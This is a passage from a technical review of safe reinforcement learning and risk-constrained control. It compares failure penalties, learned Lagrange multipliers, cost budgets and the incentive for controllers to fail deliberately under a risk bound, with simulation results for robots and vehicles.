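where K is the ratio of failed to safe weight at p = 0. The left-hand side is the odds of failure. If K is positive and finite, the risk is a smooth, steadily falling function of the penalty and never reaches zero.

This relation also shows how sensitive the risk is to the penalty. In the simulation of a small robot, c is 0.01, so raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.13 divides the odds of failure by e⁸, or about 3,000. That fits the sharp change in the robot's behaviour between these two penalties.

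### Dual ascent and the simulations

To find the right penalty, Patil and colleagues use dual ascent. They first check whether the policy with no penalty is safe enough. If it isn't, they start from some positive penalty and repeatedly apply the update

p ← p + γ · (ρ(p) − η)

where γ is here a step size and not a discount factor. The penalty rises while the controller is too risky and falls while it is too cautious. Unlike bisection, the update uses the size of the error as well as its sign. By the odds formula, the updates converge for any bound if γ is below 8c and the risk estimates are accurate. In principle, the formula makes the updates unnecessary, because a single good estimate of K gives the right penalty directly as c · ln(K(1 − η)/η).

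The robot has to reach the origin from (−0.3, 0.3) within 2 units of time. It drifts towards the origin even without control, and the controller adjusts its velocity. The car's five state variables are its two position coordinates, speed, heading and front-wheel angle. Its controller sets the acceleration and how fast the front-wheel angle changes. The car has 10 units of time to reach the origin from (−0.4, −0.4).

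| | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 5 |
| Constant c | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Step size γ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Simulated runs per estimate | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Computing time per control step | 0.04 s | 0.48 s |

For the robot, they also solved the equation on a grid of 96 × 96 points. This took about 10.28 seconds for a given penalty, but it gave the control for every state and time, while sampling gives it only for the current state. The sampled solution was also noisier. For the car, they used only sampling because a five-dimensional grid required too much computation.

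Patil's doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), reports how many updates earlier versions of these simulations needed. The robot took about 3 updates on average, each lasting 3 seconds with sampling and 20 seconds on the grid. A vehicle with four state variables took 4 updates of 2.9 seconds each, and the car took 11 updates of 12 seconds each. For the robot, the penalty and the risk did not change steadily with the bound as they should, which Patil attributes to numerical error.

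These results show that the method is practical for small systems, but the algorithm stops once the estimated risk is within 0.01 of the bound, on either side. That error is minor for a bound of 0.5, but with a bound of 0.01 the algorithm could accept a controller that fails almost twice as often as permitted. Bisection avoids this if the designer keeps the cautious end of the bracket, though errors in the risk estimate could still put the true risk above the bound. The simulations also use systems that are stable without control, and Patil and colleagues warn that unstable ones would need additional care.

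On the delivery robot, dual ascent would never settle, because the risk jumps from one side of the bound to the other at a penalty of 88.9. With small steps, the penalty stays near that value and dual ascent selects the fast route in about 4/9 of the updates. The last policy is therefore either too risky or too cautious, but a policy drawn at random from a long stretch of updates is close to the optimal mixture. Methods that adjust the multiplier during operation use the same effect.

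### Penalising only the excess risk

A designer could also penalise risk only when it exceeds the bound:

G(π) − p · max(0, ρ(π) − η)

With this objective, the delivery robot can use its whole risk allowance of 0.05 without penalty, and the best mixture earns 5.56. Exceeding the bound earns at most 88.9 more per unit of risk, so any p above 88.9 makes the robot stop exactly at the bound. Setting p much higher does no harm. At p = 1,000 the robot still earns 5.56, while a failure penalty of 1,000 would send it along the sheltered route. If the robot must commit to one route, any p above 100 selects the middle route, which no failure penalty can do. More generally, when mixed policies are available and the bound has some slack, any p above p_max is large enough to enforce the bound.

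But this penalty is no longer an ordinary reward, because the amount deducted for a crash depends on how often the controller would have crashed on other runs. A coin flip between the sheltered and fast routes has a risk of 0.05 and incurs no penalty, while the fast route alone incurs a penalty of 0.05p. The score of a mixed policy is therefore not the average of the scores of the policies it mixes. The Bellman equation relies on such averages, so it does not apply, and the designer cannot optimize the new objective directly with standard software.

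The way to optimise it leads back to the search over failure penalties. For any number x, p · max(0, x) is the largest value of p′x for p′ between 0 and p. The best policy under the new objective is therefore the one that does best against the least favourable value of p′ in

G(π) − p′ · (ρ(π) − η)

This is the Lagrangian again, with an upper limit on the multiplier. Each fixed p′ gives an ordinary penalised problem. The two kinds of penalty are the same only when η = 0, because any nonzero risk then exceeds the bound.

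## Deliberate failure under a risk bound, and a formulation that removes the incentive

An exact solution to the bounded-risk problem may include deliberate failure. If failed runs have low cost, the optimal policy uses the whole risk allowance η to reduce cost. This is the main objection to risk bounds themselves, and a more accurate solution method does not remove it.

The papers that raise the objection score each run by its cost, such as the fuel or battery charge it uses, which the controller should keep low. A cost is a negative reward, so the earlier results still hold with the sign reversed.

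### Why the best policy gives up

Schmid and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a system that has three states and one decision. The controller can do nothing, which costs 0 and always fails, or try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. At least a quarter of runs must be safe, so η = 0.75.

If the controller tries with probability θ, its expected cost is θ and it succeeds with probability θ/2. To reach a safety of 0.25 at the lowest expected cost, it must try half the time.

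| Policy | Expected cost | Safe runs | Runs that fail after trying | Runs that fail without trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Try half the time | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Trying half the time is the only optimal policy, and two thirds of its failures are deliberate. The deliberate failures don't lower the cost of successful runs, which is 1 under either policy.

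The same thing happens whenever giving up is free. Suppose some policy has expected cost C and succeeds with probability V, which is more than the bound requires. The controller can follow it in a fraction (1 − η)/V of runs and give up in the rest, at an expected cost of

(1 − η) · C/V

The best policy to combine with giving up is therefore the one with the lowest cost per success, C/V, whatever the bound. Tightening the bound makes the controller use this policy more often, and the policy itself stays the same until the controller has to try every time.

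This matches what Schmid and colleagues found for the simulated vehicle that could take a shortcut through a narrow slit. As they raised the required success rate, the average cost over all runs rose linearly, while the average cost of successful runs stayed the same. Only the number of vehicles left standing at the start changed.

A similar problem arises within a run. Once the flag for past failure drops to 0, nothing the controller does can make the run safe again, so the controller minimises only cost. Schmid and colleagues (2023) call such policies "controversial" for many applications, and Schmid and colleagues (2024) call the behaviour "hedonistic".

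Giving up can also be the safe option. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) maximises the probability of reaching a goal while limiting the probability of entering a forbidden set. In its example, the controller can wait forever at no risk, or make attempts that each end the run with probability 0.1. Suppose that one in ten of the runs that end do so in the forbidden set and the rest reach the goal, and that the risk bound is 0.09. The best policy makes a single random choice at the start. With probability 0.9 it keeps trying until the run ends, and otherwise it waits forever, so it reaches the goal in 81 per cent of runs.

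A controller that randomizes independently at every step, with the same probabilities each time, cannot do this. If it has any chance of trying at each step, the run eventually ends and the risk is 0.1, which breaks the bound, so the controller can never try. Abandoned runs count as safe in this problem but as failures in the three-state example, so whether giving up uses the risk allowance depends on how the designer defines failure.

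Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, saw a similar split on a grid with 45 obstacles. Their policy seemed to choose at random between taking a route to the destination that was not safe enough and wandering around an area without obstacles. This is weaker evidence, because no policy could have met the test's requirements.

### Reversible and irreversible failures

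According to Schmid and colleagues (2026), deliberate failure is tolerable when the violation is reversible. If a building's controller lets the rooms reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer, it saves money, and the rooms can cool down again. An owner who accepts discomfort on one day in twenty would presumably want those to be the days when cooling is most expensive.

An airline that minimises fuel use subject to a bound on crashes, by contrast, would not count the fuel left unburned after a crash as a saving. Schmid and colleagues therefore argue that the calculation should exclude the fuel used on flights that crash.

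The 2023 paper instead describes the bounded-risk problem as suited to tasks that restart from the same state after a fixed number of steps, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter after a violation. A limit on room temperature still matters after a violation. Under a joint bound for the whole day, however, a room that reaches 26 °C has already failed, so the cheapest policy is to switch off the cooling until midnight. A stage-wise bound or a per-step penalty would serve the occupants better, because every further hot hour would then count.

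### Counting only the cost of safe runs

Schmid and colleagues (2026) propose leaving failed runs out of the cost. They give each complete run a weight a between 0 and 1, and choose the weights together with the policy:

minimise E[ a · cost ]

subject to E[ a · safe ] ≥ 1 − η

Here "safe" is 1 for a run that never fails and 0 for a run that does. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary bounded-risk problem. Otherwise a failed run should get a weight of 0, because a larger weight can add to the cost but cannot help meet the constraint. A failure with a low cost then has no advantage over one with a high cost.

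It might seem simpler to give every safe run a weight of 1. Schmid and colleagues point out that the controller could then remove an expensive run from the total by making it fail. They therefore allow expensive safe runs to have a weight of 0 as well. If p is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, the best weights are

a = 1 if the run is safe and costs less than p, and a = 0 otherwise

(The paper prints the cut-off as pη, but the problem its algorithm solves gives p.) A run with a weight of 0 affects neither the cost nor the constraint, so the controller gains nothing by crashing it.

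In the three-state example, the controller can now try every time and give each safe run a weight of 1/2. The weighted safety is 0.25, as required, and half of all runs are actually safe. But trying only half the time and giving each safe run a weight of 1 has the same weighted cost, 0.25. Both policies are optimal, so the new formulation removes the reward for giving up but doesn't discourage it.

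Schmid and colleagues suggest a second optimisation to select the safest of the tied policies, but their version maximises the weighted safety, which cannot break the tie. Every optimal solution with a cost above zero has a weighted safety of exactly 1 − η, because otherwise smaller weights would reduce the cost. The second optimisation would work if it maximised the unweighted probability of staying safe, with the weighted cost and the constraint held fixed. In the example, it would then select the policy that always tries.

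They found no measurable ties in tasks with more steps. Noise gives almost every attempt some chance of succeeding at low cost, and a controller that gives up loses that chance.

Earlier planning work also counted only successful runs. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, by Teichteil-Königsbuch, minimises the average cost of the paths that reach the goal, but only among policies that maximise the probability of reaching it. This leaves no risk allowance to exploit, but it can be overcautious if the designer would accept a lower probability.

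*Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) distinguishes two ways of leaving out unsuccessful runs. The partial expectation counts them as zero, while the conditional expectation averages over successful runs only and equals the partial expectation divided by the probability of success. An unconstrained controller that minimised the partial expectation of cost could make it zero by never succeeding. The new formulation prevents this by fixing the weighted share of safe runs at 1 − η, so minimising their weighted total cost also minimises their weighted average cost.

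### Storing the accumulated cost

The controller learns only at the end whether a run counts, so the algorithm cannot charge costs as they arise. Schmid and colleagues add a variable c to the state that stores the cost so far. It starts at 0 and follows the rule

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + cost of step k

After the last step, the controller makes an extra, virtual decision about whether to count the run. If it does, it incurs the whole accumulated cost at once. The final state now contains everything needed to score the run, including whether it failed. The problem is again a constrained Markov decision process, which the designer can solve by dynamic programming and bisection on p. Schmid and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the time and the enlarged state.

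For a fixed p, the controller maximises the average score, where a safe run scores max(0, p − cost) and a failed run scores 0. In effect, each run starts with a budget of p, and its score is whatever is left if it finishes safely.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) used a similar idea for a related problem, with a computable threshold on the accumulated reward. Here p can serve as the threshold. Once a run's accumulated cost exceeds p, the run can no longer count, so its exact cost does not matter.

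### The delivery robot and four other maps

Schmid and colleagues tested the new formulation on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target area without entering an unsafe one, with a required success probability of 0.6. The cost measured how much the robot drove. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes gave up, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Over 1,000 simulations, its successful runs had an average cost of 21.8. With the new formulation, the average was 19.7, about a tenth less, because the robot took a shorter and riskier route.

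They then compared the methods on four other maps, with the same required success probability and a limit of 15 steps. They computed the standard and new policies by dynamic programming, and also trained a neural network on the new problem by reinforcement learning. The table gives average costs over 1,000 simulations.

| Map | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: new | Successful runs: new, learned | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: new | Failed runs: new, learned |
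|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 7.77 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 11.67 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.28 |

With dynamic programming, the new formulation lowered the cost of successful runs on every map, by between 1 per cent (Simple) and 24 per cent (Balls). Its failed runs had a much higher cost, because the vehicle failed on the way to the target instead of staying near the start. Averaged over all runs, the new policy's cost was between 1 and 27 per cent higher than the standard policy's. Some increase is expected, since the standard method minimises that average.

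The learned policy had a lower cost on successful runs than the standard policy only on Simple. It did worse on the other three maps, and on Simple-Slit it never used the slit. Schmid and colleagues suggest that this may be due to their training procedure, which started from a very safe policy and then adjusted p towards the required success rate. The network may therefore have settled on a cautious route. The averages in the table also imply that the learned policies succeeded in 63 to 66 per cent of runs, compared with 56 to 62 per cent for the others, so part of their extra cost came from being safer.

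On the map with the narrow slit, a larger p gave higher success rates but also raised the average cost of successful runs, from 12.41 at p = 14 to 16.99 at p = 20.

These experiments count a run as a failure if the vehicle enters the unsafe area or does not arrive in time, so they model missed deliveries better than crashed aircraft. Under the standard method, most failures occur because the vehicle stays near the start, whereas under the new one, most result from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. A designer who minds collisions more than missed deliveries might therefore prefer the standard policy. Omidi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting only the probability of entering the forbidden set.

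### What the remedy costs

The additional variable makes the computation much larger. Schmid and colleagues divided the map into 50 × 50 cells and the accumulated cost into 225 levels, which gives 562,500 states instead of 2,500. Solving the problem for one value of p took 80 to 110 seconds. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes on these small maps.

The grid also introduces errors. Schmid and colleagues bound the resulting loss of safety but not the error in cost. The controller adds up the costs assigned to the grid cells instead of the costs it actually incurs, so its running total can drift from the true one.

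A less obvious drawback is that past spending changes how much risk the controller takes. Suppose that p = 20 and an aircraft can finish its flight by a safe route that costs 1.9 or by a shortcut that costs 1 and crashes half the time. (The numbers are made up.)

| Cost so far | Score for the safe route | Average score for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | 9.5 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The controller takes the safe route if it has accumulated no cost, but takes the shortcut if its cost has already reached 18, because failure can then lower its score only slightly. Under an ordinary failure penalty of 20, it would take the safe route in both cases. Once the cost passes p, the run scores 0 whatever happens next, so a deliberate crash scores the same as a safe landing. A rule that breaks ties in favour of safety would prevent that crash, but it would not stop the controller from taking the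 shortcut.

### Whether a failure penalty could remove the incentive

In the three-state example, a one-time failure penalty p above 2 is enough to make the controller always try, because giving up costs p and trying costs 1 + p/2. Half of its runs are then safe. However, this does not solve the original bounded-risk problem, because the expected cost excluding the penalty is 1, and the risk bound allows a cost of 0.5. At p = 2, the solution of the bounded-risk problem is optimal, but so is giving up every time.

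Schmid and colleagues (2023) argue that a constant penalty on unsafe states neither solves the bounded-risk problem nor guarantees sensible behaviour. For example, their fishery controller deliberately crashes the stock under a per-step penalty.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) explains what a finite penalty does in tasks with a goal. If the penalty for a dead end is D, the controller gives up and takes the penalty once the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. This is reasonable if the designer can say what reaching the goal is worth. With an infinite penalty, every policy that might hit a dead end has an infinite expected cost, so the paper instead first maximizes the probability of success and then minimizes the cost of successful runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch uses the same criterion.

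A failure penalty leaves some incentive to fail at low cost because the objective still counts the cost of failed runs. Apart from a constant, the penalised objective gives a safe run a score of p − cost and a failed run a score of −cost, so failing deliberately at no cost scores better than trying and failing. In the safe-run formulation, both score 0, the lowest possible score, so giving up is never strictly better than trying. For a fixed p, this score is still an ordinary reward, but only if the state includes the accumulated cost.

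## Penalties, multipliers and risk budgets in learned controllers

Dynamic programming and linear programming store a separate value for every state, and most robots have far too many states for that. Engineers instead train a neural network on simulated or real runs, and the network generalises from the states in its training data to others. Some of the guarantees for penalties then no longer apply.

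### What a large penalty does to a network

Massiani and colleagues warn that a large penalty on doomed states can distort the values of viable ones. An approximation much cruder than a neural network is enough to show how. Suppose four states lie in a row. Position 0 is doomed and has value −p. The other three are viable, and their values fall with distance from the edge because the goal is near it. The designer replaces the four values with the straight line that fits them best.

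| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, p = 10 | −10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted line, p = 10 | −5.8 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Fitted line, p = 100 | −68.8 | −38.6 | −8.4 | 21.8 |

The line ranks the viable states in reverse order, so the controller would head away from its goal, and the errors grow with the penalty. A neural network can fit a curve, but it has to learn a drop of size p from limited data. When p is large, a small relative error in that drop can exceed the differences that matter for the task.

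Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, varied the penalty for unsafe runs on a simulated double pendulum whose ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with extreme safety costs. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 brought some of them back, although the differences were small. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

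Large penalties can also stop a controller from exploring. A robot that has just started learning to walk falls on almost every attempt, so under a heavy penalty for falling it scores best by standing still and collects no data about walking. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes a method that keeps its penalty weight fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration, and adjusts it only at test time. As a result, some safety violations occur during training.

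### Rewarding randomness

A designer can keep the fixed penalty and add entropy regularisation, which rewards the controller for acting randomly. Engineers mostly use it to make learning algorithms explore. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues study its effect on the finished controller.

The entropy of a choice is 0 if the controller always picks the same action, and ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. The objective becomes

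G(π) + α · H(π) − p · ρ(π)

where H(π) is the expected discounted sum of the entropies along a run, and α, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth.

On a grid with four possible moves, a state next to a cliff has only three safe ones. A safe controller can collect at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10 of entropy there, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open, which favours staying away from the edge. The effect spreads outwards, because a move towards the cliff from two cells away leads to a state where less entropy is available. The controller therefore tends to favour states that leave it many viable future actions, where a random disturbance is less likely to be fatal.

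However, the reward for randomness also makes the controller take unsafe actions. The optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value and α is the temperature, so every action has some chance of being chosen. If an unsafe action is worth D less than the best one, its probability is at most e^(−D/α). For this bound to keep the probability below one in a thousand, D must be at least 6.9α, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

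Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any δ > 0, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action below δ. This limits the risk of each action, not of a whole mission, so they deploy the policy's mode, which takes the most likely action in each state. In their noiseless setting, the mode is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

They tested the idea on three tasks:

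- On a grid with a cliff, higher temperatures gave paths further from the edge that took longer to reach the target. If the temperature is too high, the mode may never go to the target at all.
- A pendulum started upright and failed if it tilted more than 90 degrees. The reward drew it towards a tilt of 40 degrees, from which its motor was too weak to recover. With a penalty of 90, all the controllers leaned towards the target without falling, and those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright.
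- A one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty of 500, hopped more slowly at higher temperatures. Some controllers simply stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

The pendulum and hopper controllers were trained without noise, then tested with random disturbances added to their actions. Those trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances. Each success rate comes from 100 episodes, so even a perfect score is weak evidence for a strict bound on failure probability. A controller that fails in 3 per cent of episodes would complete 100 without failing about one time in twenty.

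Massiani and colleagues leave a precise theory of the link between entropy and robustness to future work. For now, the temperature gives the designer a safety margin but no corresponding failure probability. Entropy also doesn't account for how similar actions are, so adding ten near-copies of a safe action in one state makes that state more attractive to the controller but no safer.

### Multipliers that change during training

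The designer can also let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. After each batch of runs, the algorithm improves the network slightly under the current penalty, then updates the penalty by dual ascent, using the measured cost and its limit in place of the risk and its bound. The update keeps the penalty from falling below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the penalty p as a learned price of violating the constraint.

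Most of this work limits the average total cost of an episode, which is different from limiting the probability of failure. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest.

Some methods aim for a required probability of safety. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), for example, adjusts a penalty weight during training to reach one. Its theorem shows that the weight stays within set limits, but not that the final controller achieves the required probability.

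*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) expresses a probability limit as a reward. At the relevant time step, the controller receives a reward equal to the permitted probability, minus 1 if the unwanted event happens. The average reward is at least zero exactly when the limit holds. For a whole episode, the paper applies the same formula at every step, but this limits the discounted share of steps on which the event happens, not the chance that it ever happens. The two limits agree if the permitted probability is zero, as it was for falls in the paper's experiment.

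Ishihara and colleagues trained a controller to make a robot with six telescopic legs stand up from random poses. They set the ordinary reward to zero and expressed the whole task as constraints, balanced by learned multipliers. The controller reached the upright pose in simulation and on the real robot, while controllers trained with five hand-designed rewards failed to reach it in simulation. The researchers do not claim that every possible reward would fail.

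If the limit is zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so under the simple update the penalty can never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* set the limit to zero on Safety Gym, an older suite of simulated robot tasks. The multiplier methods could not earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

### Why multipliers oscillate

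One cause of oscillation is delay. The penalty is a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing while the controller learns to be safe. By the time the cost falls to the limit, the penalty is too high and the controller becomes overcautious. The penalty then shrinks, and the cost rises again.

To dampen this cycle, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, make the penalty also respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation gets worse when a network supplies a separate multiplier for each state, and adds a quadratic penalty on violations to reduce the oscillation.

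Damping does not remove the other cause, which is that several policies may tie at the right penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent with a changing multiplier on their monitoring problem, in which the agent must divide its time between regions. Over 400,000 stretches of ten steps, it met the requirements on average but kept switching between policies that were each wrong. Delay made this worse. In one case, the weight on region R₁ passed the critical value of 1 at about stretch 382,000, but the agent did not relearn to stay in that region until about stretch 390,000.

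The designer therefore cannot safely stop training at any point and keep the current network. Drawing at random from all the policies would work, but storing every network is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. With a single risk bound, the designer could try storing only two networks, one cautious and one bold.

A steady multiplier does not prove that the policy is right either. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) reports a ride-hailing simulation in which the multiplier rose from near zero and settled in a narrow band. That is encouraging, but the delivery robot's penalty would also stay close to the value at which two routes tie, even while the robot kept switching between them.

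Rewarding randomness can break such a tie. Suppose the delivery robot receives a bonus for the entropy of its route choice, with weight α = 1. It then takes each route with probability proportional to e^(G − pρ), so its risk changes smoothly with the penalty p. At p = 83.4, its risk is 0.0499 and its expected reward is 5.43. This is 0.13 less than the best mixture earns (5.56), but the updates can settle on a single policy.

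### Fixed and learned multipliers compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three approaches on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The first was a fixed penalty, for which they trained controllers with 25 different values and picked the best one for each cost limit. The other two were the simple update above and a version of the update by Stooke and colleagues. The table gives average return and, after the slash, average cost on the four navigation tasks, over ten training runs of 35 million steps each.

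| Task | Cost limit | Fixed | Simple update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
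| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

At a limit of 10, only the simple update kept the average cost within the limit on all four tasks. At a limit of 25, it did so only on Circle, though it exceeded the limit only slightly on the other three. At this higher limit, the PID update had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit on three of the four tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that researchers should test several cost limits. On Goal, for example, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the simple update's return from 22.8 to 6.6.

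Spoor and colleagues set to zero the term that responds to changes in cost, so the comparison does not fully test the remedy by Stooke and colleagues. The fixed penalty also required more training than it appears to, since finding it took 25 rounds. All these figures are average costs, so they do not measure how often a controller fails.

### Multipliers that keep changing in operation

If no single policy is right, the controller can keep switching between policies after training, as the agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does. In training, its network receives random states and multipliers and learns to maximise the weighted reward, using any standard learning algorithm. In operation, all the multipliers start at zero, and the agent updates them at fixed intervals.

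As long as a multiplier stays above zero, it equals the accumulated shortfall times a constant. In the monitoring problem, the weight on R₁ passed 1 at stretch 989, and the agent's probability of staying in R₁ jumped from 0 to 1 in the same stretch. The change was immediate because the network had already learned the policy for the new weight.

The guarantee of meeting the requirements in the long run with probability 1 holds if some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, rewards are bounded, and each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Under these assumptions, the return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

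The operator of a fleet of delivery robots could do something similar by carrying the penalty from one trip to the next. With η = 0.05 and a step size of 1, a failed trip raises the penalty by 0.95 and a safe trip lowers it by 0.05. If the penalty starts at zero, the robots take the fast route, and the penalty rises by an average of about 0.05 per trip. It takes roughly 1,800 trips to reach the tie at 88.9, and about 180 of them fail, twice as many as the bound allows. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the operator would do better to start with a high penalty.

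### Keeping a cost budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues put the remaining safety budget in the state instead of a multiplier. The budget z starts at a chosen amount, and in their experiments each step simply subtracts its safety cost:

z ← z − safety cost of this step

Once z is negative, a large constant n replaces the ordinary task cost at every step. The controller can therefore take more risk while it has plenty of budget and less as the budget runs down.

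This is hard avoidance on a larger state, where the failure set contains every state with a negative budget. If n is infinite, the controller must stay within the budget with probability 1, which noise may make impossible. A finite n approximates this, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge as n grows.

A cost budget is therefore not a risk budget of the kind that Chow and Pavone use. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a budget below 1 forbids crashing and a budget of 1 or more allows a crash on every run, so no budget can set the allowed risk of a crash at 5 per cent.

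In 2022, Sootla and colleagues compared this method with two multiplier methods built on the same kind of learning algorithm, using a Safety Gym task with a simulated car.

| Method | Average safety cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the state | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiplier, simple update | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Multiplier, PID update | 13.72 | 83.00 |

The PID update had a lower average cost than the simple update but a worse 99th percentile, so the average alone would be misleading. The budget method did much better on both measures. Some of its runs, at most 1 per cent, still had a safety cost, so those runs must have averaged at least 22. On the related task with a simpler robot, the budget method had a worse average task cost than the multiplier method, because in a few runs the controller favoured safety over the task.

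The controller needs the budget as an input. When Sootla and colleagues removed that input in the double pendulum task, the controller became much more cautious and left much of its budget unused. A network trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also handle different budgets without retraining.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) store the accumulated cost instead, which carries the same information if the budget is fixed. They show that the form of the penalty determines which requirement the controller meets.

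| Penalty on a run that exceeds the cost limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Infinite | Every run stays within the limit |
| Proportional to the run's total cost, and large enough | The average cost, or the probability of exceeding the limit, is within its bound, but the return may not be the best possible |
| The same amount for every such run | The return is the best possible for some bound on the probability of exceeding the limit |
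| Proportional to the excess over the limit | The return is the best possible for some bound on the average excess |

The words "for some bound" matter. A constant penalty is an ordinary failure penalty, so the designer still cannot choose the bound in advance.

Jiang and colleagues tested their algorithms on tasks including an 8 × 8 grid with pits, where the average cost had to be at most 2. Their controllers met this limit after about 1,000 episodes. Of the two competing methods, one got more reward but had over twice the permitted cost, and the other learned more slowly and also exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues did not test a bound on the probability of exceeding the limit, because they found no existing method to compare with.

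### Combining a budget with a multiplier

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) compares a controller that uses only its remaining budget with one that also uses a multiplier. Both use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to adapt to an unfamiliar task over repeated episodes without changing its parameters. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that does not. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely.

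They tested both on five simulated tasks. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot must find a hidden goal while avoiding hidden hazards, and the return is the share of episodes in which it succeeds. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a hidden speed limit.

| Task | Return, budget only | Return, with multiplier | Episodes over budget, budget only | Episodes over budget, with multiplier |
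|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

On the fifth task, a grid with a hidden goal, the multiplier version exceeded its budget 4.9 percentage points less often, but its return was about 7 per cent lower. It did not achieve both a higher return and a lower rate of exceeding its budget on any task.

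The multiplier version had a lower average cost than the version without a multiplier on all five tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, it exceeded its budget more often, although the average excess when it did was about 13, compared with 20 for the other version. Someone who looked only at average cost would call the multiplier version safer on HalfCheetah, but someone who had to limit the probability of exceeding the budget would prefer the other version.

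Most of the large improvement on Ant did not come from the multiplier. With the multiplier held at zero, the same network exceeded its budget in 21.0 per cent of episodes, and the multiplier reduced this only to 18.4 per cent. Kwon and colleagues note that variation in training can cause differences between the two networks. On Ant, the multiplier also raised the average excess over the budget per episode from 1.56 to 2.23.

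Neither controller reliably stayed within the budget, even though both were given it. Both learned by imitating a teacher that exceeded the budget in 5 to 33 per cent of episodes, depending on the task and the teacher's skill. The multiplier can correct for this only after an episode has gone over budget, and it acts only on the predicted cost of the next step, so it cannot steer the controller away from an action whose cost comes later.
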